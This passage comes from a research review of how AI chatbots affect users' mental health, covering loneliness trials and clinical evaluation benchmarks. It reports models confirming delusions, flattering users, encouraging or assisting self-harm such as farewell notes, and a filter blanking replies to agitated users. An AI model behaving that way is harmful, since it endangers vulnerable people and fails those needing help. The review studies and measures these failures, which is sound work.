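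The order of messages gives limited evidence about cause. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to write romantic messages and to keep talking.

In the logs, chatbots on the market endorsed delusions, claimed to be conscious and sometimes encouraged self-harm in conversations with people who report serious consequences. That is a good reason to test new models for the same behaviour, and a test called DelusionEval is based on similar logs.

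### Trials and surveys on loneliness and attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

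By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also spent less time socialising. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes. The differences between the randomised groups were very small. People who used a voice version were less lonely than those who typed by a few hundredths of a point on a four-point scale, and less dependent on the chatbot by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier, but also slightly less dependent, than choosing topics freely did. These estimates adjust for the time people spent chatting, which the voice versions increased. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo part of the benefit of randomising.

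More worryingly, people who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had felt at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the team's two preregistered questions, which concern the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation rather than the amount of use.

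The British trial by Kirk and colleagues gives better evidence on attachment because it randomly assigned people to chatbots that differed in warmth. When conversations ended, people with warmer models felt about 6 points sadder out of 100 than people with colder ones. They also felt about 10 points better understood and relied on the model nearly 3 points more. Attachment was highest with moderately warm models, not the warmest. The finding matters outside the trial because models have been getting warmer. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of how much they seek a relationship with the user, and the average rose by almost a point a year.

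In the same trial, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the model nearly 9 points more than people who discussed politics. Personal topics slightly lowered dependence in the OpenAI and MIT trial, but the two teams measured different things. Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the model's advice as reliance, and a model can give more advice about a personal problem than about a policy debate. Fang and colleagues measured distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

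Neither trial randomly assigned people to a month without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) came closer by having 183 participants either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. But with only about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

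The survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues covers a much longer period, but without random assignment. How intensively people used the app at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. The only link was indirect, through continued use, and it was small. People whose initial use was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above the average ended up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing by that route. Only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey. The true link could be stronger if people who were doing especially badly dropped out, or weaker if contented people did.

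The trials also involved much lighter use than the cases that cause most concern. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Some users in the Stanford logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. A chatbot that has little effect on an average adult who uses it for five minutes a day could still harm someone who uses it for hours a day.

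### Evidence that chatbots help

Several studies have found that chatbots relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and were clearly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and several that link companion use to greater loneliness. Both sets of findings could be right, because a chatbot can comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely over a year.

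The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed for mental health. Moore and colleagues summarise a trial in which Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot, or a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly among those who used Therabot, compared with those who waited. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, at several institutions. Resilience rose over time in the app group and stayed level in the control group. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, even those who barely used it.

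The Therabot trial measured clinical symptoms in people who already had a disorder, which none of the trials on harm did. This is partly because researchers cannot ethically expose people to harm on purpose. Trials will therefore tend to produce evidence of benefit sooner than evidence of serious harm, regardless of whether chatbots do more good or more harm.

A waiting list is also a weak comparison. People on the list know they are getting nothing yet, so part of Therabot's advantage may come from attention and hope rather than the chatbot's replies. The Replika trial gave its control group something to do and found no overall effect.

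The results for Therabot and Flourish may not carry over to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can design a therapy chatbot's replies for a single purpose, whereas a general assistant also writes code, plays fictional characters and discusses almost anything the user raises. Trial participants have agreed to take part in a study of their mental health, and researchers check on them. Someone who opens ChatGPT may have no diagnosis, nobody to check on them and no plan to discuss their health. The Therabot trial covered depression, anxiety and eating disorders, so it provides no evidence about psychosis or mania, in which an agreeable reply can be especially harmful.

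Whether findings carry over affects many people. Moore and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health. The evidence of harm may also not carry over to current models, because most of the Stanford conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default model.

### How strong the causal case is

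The evidence that chatbots cause harm is strongest for emotional dependence. Kirk and colleagues randomised the model's warmth, so it is reasonable to conclude that warmth caused the extra attachment. It is less clear whether this attachment grows into reliance that impairs daily life, because the warmer models had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety or loneliness within the month. The next step would be a longer trial with people who already use chatbots heavily. Researchers could ethically assign half the volunteers to a less warm model or a daily time limit and test whether their daily lives improved.

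The evidence that chatbots contribute to delusions consists of a plausible mechanism and a growing number of cases, without a comparison group. Friends and relatives usually express some doubt when a person tells them about a conspiracy. In one group of Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, the model instead called users' theories of persecution "CONFIRMED" and treated coincidences as proof, while the theories grew more elaborate over dozens of exchanges. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

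The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health issue, but it noted research suggesting that they might amplify delusional thinking in people who are already vulnerable. There is fairly good evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions once a person has begun to express them, because researchers can see this happen in chat logs. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is weak, since researchers cannot tell from the logs what would have happened without the chatbot.

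Nobody can yet say whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. Some people would die by suicide after talking to a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, or more than 1,500 a week. Press reports and lawsuits publicize a few such deaths. The news rarely covers people whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help, but Fang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots may help prevent suicide.

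A chat log can still be strong evidence about one person, for instance if it shows a chatbot encouraging someone who had just said they wanted to die. That reply is dangerous whatever effect chatbots have on average, so a developer does not need population statistics to justify preventing it.

The trials were also far too small to detect an effect on suicide. In US surveys, about 6 adults in 1,000 report a suicide attempt in a given year, which would mean about one attempt among 2,000 people over four weeks. A trial would need more than 900,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20% increase over the same period. Only the largest developers have that many users, and they would still need health records or follow-up surveys to find out who had attempted suicide.

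## How mental health tests of AI models work and what they found

Most mental health tests use simulated users to avoid exposing real people to harm. One language model plays the user, the model under test replies, and another model scores the conversation. These tests are cheap enough to run thousands of times across dozens of models. They can measure model behaviour relevant to risk, but not psychological harm itself.

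### One test from start to finish

Testers begin with a persona, a set of instructions that describes who the simulated user is and what they want. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* contains 30 personas. A shared instruction tells the language model to talk naturally as the user, to steer towards a goal without stating it, and never to ask for a method of self-harm or violence. One persona is a user with paranoid experiences who describes coincidences "in a way that invites the AI to treat them as meaningful".

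To simulate a man who believes that his neighbours are signalling to him with their porch light, testers might specify that he has slept badly for three weeks, that his sister thinks he is imagining the signals, and that he wants the chatbot to agree with him. The simulated user first complains about his sleep, then mentions the light, and by the fourth message asks whether he should go next door and tell the neighbours that he knows. It writes each message after reading the chatbot's last reply, so it can press harder when the chatbot resists. Other tests fix the user's messages in advance. This makes the comparison more controlled because every model receives the same messages, but the user can't react to the model's replies.

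An automated judge then reads the conversation with a rubric. Some rubrics ask for a rating from 1 to 10. Others list yes-or-no criteria and give each a weight, so that important ones count for more:

conversation score = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight

With an invented rubric of five criteria, two models might score as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
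| Acknowledges that the man is frightened | 4 | Met | Missed |
| Does not confirm that the neighbours are signalling | 10 | Missed | Met |
| Asks about his sleep | 5 | Met | Missed |
| Suggests a doctor or someone he trusts | 8 | Met | Met |
| Discourages him from confronting the neighbours | 8 | Met | Met |
| Score | 35 | 25 ÷ 35 = 71% | 26 ÷ 35 = 74% |

Model A was kind and gave sensible advice, but it also told the man that the timing of the light did seem deliberate. Model B told him curtly that nobody was signalling and that he should see a doctor.

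Models can answer differently each time, so testers repeat each conversation. Suppose Model A meets every criterion on its second attempt and repeats its first result on the third, while Model B gets the same result every time. Model A now averages 81% and Model B 74%, even though Model A confirmed the delusion in two of the three conversations and Model B never did. If the testers had given the delusion criterion a weight of 20 instead of 10, Model B would lead by 80% to 70%. Choosing the weights is a clinical judgement, and in this example it determines which model looks safer.

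The testers also need to know whether the judge is any good, so they ask clinicians to score a sample of the same replies. Simple agreement can mislead when most replies pass. If a judge and a clinician each pass 90% of replies at random, they will agree 82% of the time by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the judge and the clinician actually agree on 91% of replies:

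kappa = (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Clinicians disagree with each other too, so testers usually check whether the judge matches a clinician about as well as a second clinician would.

Finally, the testers average the scores over all attempts and personas, or report how often each behaviour occurred. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) follow the same steps in VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk.

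### SIM-VAIL: who the user is and what they want

The 30 personas belong to SIM-VAIL, the test that *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* introduced in the journal Nature Medicine in 2026. Its designers separated a user's vulnerability from the user's aim. The five vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The six aims are:

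- having a belief confirmed
- getting reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
- relying on the chatbot emotionally
- playing down symptoms
- getting permission for, or help with, a risky action
- treating distress or an extreme state as something admirable

The test ran each combination of vulnerability and aim three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and was instructed to provoke a failure. Each conversation ended when Sonnet judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions. These were overall concerning behaviour, therapeutic quality and 11 more specific ones, such as enabling self-harm, reinforcing distorted beliefs, encouraging dependence and giving unsafe medical advice.

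The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and best with users who had OCD. Their behaviour also depended on the user's aim. Users with OCD mostly received safe replies unless they wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky action. When the researchers gave the same six aims to simulated users in good mental health, the chatbots' behaviour was significantly less concerning.

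Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average rating for concerning behaviour, 1.02, which is almost the minimum. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 was the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

One Claude model had played the users and another had judged the replies, so the team repeated the Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating worsened to 1.9, which was still better than GPT-5's 3.02. But this comparison is weaker than it seems, because GPT-5's score came from the original tests with Claude models as user and judge. A fair comparison would have required rerunning the other chatbots with GPT-5 in both roles. The team also had a second OpenAI model rescore the conversations, and the two judges' scores correlated at 0.91.

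The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. The researchers explain this as a loop in which supportive replies reinforce the user's particular problem, the user escalates, and the chatbot follows. In the reports published with *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, one peer reviewer objected that rising scores do not prove a loop, because a chatbot might get worse over time no matter what the user wrote.

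The team ran two experiments to address this. In one, it found the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation and rewrote the user message just before it to be calmer. The chatbots' new replies were much less concerning, so the chatbots were reacting to what the user wrote. In the other, the team replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Changing this one message made later replies less concerning for at least five more exchanges, though the improvement was small, roughly half a point on the ten-point scale.

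Another reviewer questioned whether some of the scored behaviours are harmful. Good therapy for psychosis includes validating feelings and treating unusual experiences as common, and most untrained people would reassure a friend with OCD. The authors replied that reassurance becomes a problem when it repeatedly reinforces a symptom, and that a product available to millions around the clock should do better than an untrained friend. SIM-VAIL's self-harm ratings are therefore easier to defend than its reassurance ratings, which are based on a specialist's standard.

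To check the judge, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 correlation among the clinicians. They found 80% of the simulated users' messages plausible or genuine. Only 11 disclosed a specialty, and nine of those were general practitioners or general doctors. Microsoft AI paid for this part of the study and employs the study's senior author. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine chatbots tested.

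The simulated users were designed to make the chatbots fail. The University of Oxford, where some of the team work, warns against treating the results as estimates of how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

### Transluce's evaluation of 77 model variants

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published a much larger test on 31 August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between 157 invented users and 77 variants of AI models. Eight companies released these models between May 2024 and July 2026. The users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them to be difficult.

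Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are exploratory ones that Transluce added as it noticed them in the conversations. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and passed on anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves.

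The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support much more often than older ones. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. SIM-VAIL also found an improvement in newer models, using different personas and judges. But a user with delusions would still face far more risk from a model at 36% than from one at 2%.

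The figures for the older models may not match what people experienced. These models were no longer available in the consumer apps, so Transluce had to test them through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send messages to a model. In the apps, other instructions and safeguards may have changed the models' behaviour.

Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a task to complete. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user's own death. In rarer cases, they helped write farewell notes to relatives. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios.

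The same reply often urged the user to seek support and supplied the text they had asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply the text without expressing concern. However, counting how often a model mentions a helpline would overstate its safety, because a reply can mention one and still supply the text.

Transluce treats creative writing as a grey area. The right target for this category is probably above zero, because a model could reach zero only by also refusing requests from novelists and bereaved relatives.

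Transluce also compared the developer interface with the consumer apps, using access granted by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most outside tests, including SIM-VAIL, use the developer interface, so a company could object that its app is safer than the results suggest. Transluce found that the apps displayed banners with helpline details but were not generally safer otherwise, which weakens the objection for current models. The banners don't change the model's reply, so one can appear beside a farewell note the model has just written.

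### Tests that score how much a model helps

A model can avoid saying anything dangerous by saying very little, but someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts needs more than a minimal reply. Several newer tests award points for what the model does to help.

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages, usually one or three per conversation, and every model received the same ones. The conversations cover 23 kinds of situation, from early suicidal thoughts to recovery after an attempt.

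Each conversation has its own rubric, with about ten yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 20. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the draft criteria and added 1,731 of their own, for a total of 6,901. Only the model's final reply is graded, and its score is the share of the total weight it earns.

Three language models judge whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. The team tried 455 combinations of three judges and kept the one that agreed most with clinicians. Its average kappa with individual clinicians was 0.73, compared with 0.64 between the clinicians themselves. One of the three judges, Llama 4 Maverick, also ranked last among the tested models, mostly because it missed that users were in crisis. This suggests that checking a reply against a written criterion is easier than writing a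 good reply. A panel with three different judges produced almost the same ranking.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4% of the weighted points, the median model 71.4% and Llama 4 Maverick 41.2%. But Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in only 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%. The clinicians' own example answers scored 98.7%, but they could see the rubric while writing them, so that score shows only that the criteria can be met.

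| What the criteria ask for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Engaging with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to specific help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calming the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Giving a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Most models were good at avoiding harm but much weaker at calming the situation. The low disclaimer scores deserve less attention because they partly reflect how the team built the test. The drafting model had a fixed list of topics and put a disclaimer criterion into every rubric.

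Rein and colleagues emphasise the gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for pointing to help. The team examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them. If that sample is typical, models offered no route at all in about 2% of the conversations where they recognised the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%).

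The models' standards for a good reply also seem to differ from the clinicians'. The team showed models one of their own replies beside another that met a criterion they had missed, and asked which was better. For 85% of the rubric weight they had lost, the models did not judge the reply that met the criterion to be better, though they could identify it after reading the criterion. Better detection of distress alone would therefore not close the gap. Developers would have to train models to prefer a different kind of answer, and someone would have to decide whether the rubric is right.

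The rubric may reward long answers too much. Longer replies tended to score higher on the same conversation, and Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, against 320 for the typical model. After an adjustment for length, it fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or making a safety plan adds words. Still, 747 words is a lot for someone in acute distress to read, and the test doesn't measure whether they would read it all. The researchers found only weak evidence that the scores agree with clinicians' overall opinions of the replies. Meta also bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, which is another reason for independent researchers to repeat the test. The team has released half of the conversations, so outsiders can attempt this.

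Three user messages are too few to show what happens over a long conversation. To study this, Scale AI had people spend about 40 exchanges each trying to draw unsafe behaviour from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They succeeded in 18 of 20 conversations, most often by getting the model to excessively agree with or flatter them.

OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, released in September 2026, has 1,215 synthetic conversations and 5,262 weighted criteria, or about four per conversation. It also scores how helpful a model is in ordinary situations, so a model that answers a complaint about a bad week with a list of crisis lines would lose marks. Without such cases, a developer could improve its results by making a model treat every sad remark as an emergency. OpenAI chose the criteria and also trains models that can be scored on the test.

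Developers were already reporting scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's general test of 5,000 health conversations. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) separates out the 610 conversations about mental health, because an overall score can hide a weakness there. For example, a model that scored 90% on the other conversations and 50% on those 610 would still average about 85%.

### Delusions and models that cannot be recalled

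*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still respond with care to a distressed user who is also delusional, which DistressBench can't show. It simulated each user twice, once with a delusion and once without. Both versions began with the same casual conversation and became distressed at the same pace, ending with thoughts of harming themselves or others, so a difference in the model's behaviour between the two is probably due to the delusion.

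The team drew its 30 personas from 40 public accounts of chatbots reinforcing delusions, including news stories, court documents and people's own reports. Some of the court documents contain allegations that no court has ruled on. A language model combined details from different cases so that no persona would match a real person. The delusions were about a sentient or godlike AI, emotional dependence on an AI, or a spiritual mission. None involved persecution, the theme of the porch light example.

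Two of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are commercial models that users can reach only through their developers' services or partners. The other four have open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained network and run it. When the user was delusional, the models confirmed the delusion in the following share of their replies:

| Model | Replies confirming the delusion |
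|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under 5% each |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B | 53% to 61% |

The three smaller open-weight models also became less likely to direct the user to help when the conversation involved a delusion. During the most dangerous phase, OLMo did so at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. For Qwen, the figures were 37% and 11%. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the user's distress before replying, they recognised it almost equally often in both versions. The models seem to have directed users to help less often because they tended to accept the user's premises. The longer a model went along with a delusion, the less likely it was to intervene.

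Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, directed delusional users toward help more often than it did users who were only distressed, but it also confirmed the delusion in 41% of its replies. Transluce found a similar mixture of concern and harmful assistance in newer models.

Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve the problem. Asking it to check for delusions and then plan its reply made it confirm fewer delusions, but the models often misjudged which messages were delusional. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages that showed distress but no delusions.

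The comparison is limited evidence about open-weight models in general, because three of the four are small, the two Llama models date from 2024, and none comes from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers that Transluce included. Aquilina and colleagues argue that size can't fully explain the poor results, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama also did badly. They suspect that commercial developers use better training examples of how to comfort someone without endorsing a false belief, but they did not test this.

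If an open-weight model has this fault at release, its developer cannot recall it. OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on computers the company controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded or force anyone to switch. It also can't add a classifier or a crisis banner to someone else's app. A company that runs a companion app can keep using the faulty version for years, so testing before release matters more for these models.

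Researchers can rerun a test on an old open-weight model, or retrain the model to fix a fault, because copies of it are permanent. GPT-4o is not open-weight, and Transluce could no longer test it in the app where most people had used it.

### Where the tests agree and where their rankings differ

Across the tests, the latest commercial models seldom gave an openly dangerous answer to someone in an obvious suicidal crisis. Clinicians at Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six models with 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble with risk that appeared subtly or built up slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

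DistressBench and *Lost in Delusion* both found models that could recognise distress but failed to act on it properly. SIM-VAIL and *Lost in Delusion* both found that the same model could be safe with one kind of user and unsafe with another. These findings are more convincing than any single score because the teams used different personas, rubrics and judges.

Different models did best in different tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in SIM-VAIL and Muse Spark 1.2 in DistressBench, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were practically level in *Lost in Delusion* at refusing to confirm delusions. This is partly because the teams tested different models. But the rankings could differ even for the same models, because the tests reward different behaviour.

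| Test | The user's messages | What earns a good result |
|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | A language model tries to provoke a failure | Little concerning behaviour |
| Transluce | A language model plays difficult cases, informed by real use | Few harmful behaviours and frequent helpful ones |
| DistressBench | Clinicians wrote them in advance | A final reply with the help that clinicians asked for |
| MentalHealthBench | Synthetic | Meeting weighted criteria, including helpfulness in ordinary situations |
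| *Lost in Delusion* | A language model follows set stages of distress | Not confirming delusions, not enabling harm, and directing the user to help |

Suppose a model writes a farewell note and adds a crisis line, a kind word and a suggestion to call a friend. DistressBench would deduct points for the note but could still award most of the points for compassion and specific help. Transluce would record the note as a separate failure, however good the rest of the reply was. A short, cool reply that declines to write the note would score well on Transluce's measure of that behaviour and poorly on DistressBench.

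Even within one test, a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. In *Lost in Delusion*, the judge rated Claude Haiku 4.5 as more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, although the two were equally good at not confirming delusions. The judge and the human raters agreed only weakly about dismissiveness, so the difference is uncertain. If it is real, anyone choosing between the two models has to decide how much warmth matters when both are safe on delusions.

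The tests differ most in how they score blank replies. One model in DistressBench returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which a user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that checks only for forbidden content would pass all of these blank replies, whereas Rein and colleagues scored each one zero.

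## How well test results predict what happens to users

A test score can guide a release only if it predicts something about the people who will use the model. Researchers judge a test by its reliability and validity. A reliable test gives about the same result when repeated with a different rater, judge or run. A valid test measures what its designers intend. A test can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that reads 70 kg whoever stands on it.

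A mental health test is valid only if the score reflects how well the model behaved in the test, the model behaves much the same way with real users, and that behaviour affects their health. Researchers have studied the scores closely, behaviour with real users much less, and the effect on health hardly at all.

### Whether clinicians agree on a good reply

Test designers depend on clinicians to define a good reply. If two clinicians disagree about a reply, an automated judge's rating can't match both of theirs.

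For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of any potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences.

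The team, based mainly at Stanford, measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = variation between replies ÷ (variation between replies + variation between raters + random error)

Suppose one psychiatrist scores three replies 3, 4 and 5, and another scores the same replies 1, 2 and 3. They rank the replies identically, but the second always scores two points lower. The variance between replies is 1, the variance between raters is 2 and there is no random error, so the ICC is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 0.33.

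In the study, the psychiatrists' agreement on the eight qualities, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Across all the ratings, the ICC was 0.27, so about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the figures, but no quality reached 0.60, the usual standard for good agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and least about replies on ADHD.

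Much of the disagreement was systematic. When rating how clearly the chatbot set out its limits, one of the eight qualities, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 because so few stated outright that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another accepted any reply that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the more lenient one gave a 4.

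Interviews afterwards suggested that the three psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. The lenient one asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. The strict one worried about differences in users' cultures and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot detect. The third cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and feared that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Adding more raters would not settle this disagreement, and averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the three holds.

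The raw scores differed less than the coefficients suggest. Even on suicidal thoughts, the scores were only about 0.6 points from their average on a five-point scale. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) also falls when the replies are all of similar quality, because there is little real variation to detect. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States also cannot represent the whole profession.

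A second study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), found much better agreement when it checked VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They rated the chatbot on five things, including whether it noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human care. The team measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which can be interpreted in the same way as kappa.

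| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists with deliberately varied backgrounds | Six clinicians employed by one company |
| Material | Single replies | Conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Rating method | Scores from 1 to 5 on eight broad qualities | A form with 30 specific items, leading to one of four ratings |
| Subject | Ten kinds of risk, including suicide | Suicide risk |
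| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

Neither the choice of statistic nor the subject explains the contrast. The Stanford team also calculated alpha, and suicide was among the topics on which its psychiatrists agreed least.

The rating method probably explains part of it. VERA-MH breaks each judgement into narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot failed to give a crisis line to someone who needed one. Belli and colleagues found that this structure made clinicians more consistent with each other and with the automated judge. Similarly, clinicians agreed fairly well on DistressBench's yes-or-no criteria and less well on SIM-VAIL's ten-point scales.

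The choice of raters probably explains some of the rest. All six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test. They trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The researchers acknowledge that a shared employer may have raised the agreement. Even so, the clinicians disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

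The studies suggest that clinicians can apply a given rule consistently but would not all choose the same rule. The strict Stanford psychiatrist's rubric would require an explicit AI disclaimer, while the lenient psychiatrist's would not. Clinicians could reach an alpha of 0.77 with either rubric, and the same chatbot could pass one and fail the other.

The VERA-MH judge agreed with the clinicians' majority view about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.81. It was weaker on the most serious cases, catching 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians rated as having a high potential for harm, depending on which language model served as judge. A developer that relied on the judge alone would miss about one in five of these cases.

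### Long conversations

Most of the tests are far shorter than the conversations in which people report harm, such as those in the Stanford chat logs.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses those logs to test how the length of a conversation affects a model's replies. The researchers selected 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from the conversations of 18 people who reported psychological harm. The tested model receives the conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. An automated judge checks the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion, declaring romantic feelings or discouraging self-harm. The researchers then discard the reply and return to the original log for the next message, so the tested model never changes the course of the conversation.

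Adding earlier messages from the same conversation made the replies worse in some ways. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the short history and 41.1% with 350 more messages. One possible reason is that a longer history contains more bad replies for the model to imitate, but an effect remained after the team adjusted for how often the original chatbot had already shown each behaviour. Each 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of romantic and similar behaviour by about 6 points. Length had no clear effect on flattery or on helping with harm.

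Newer and larger models were not uniformly better:

| Model | Replies with delusion-related behaviour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% |
| GPT-4o, released later | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, released later still | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller version | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model | 64% |

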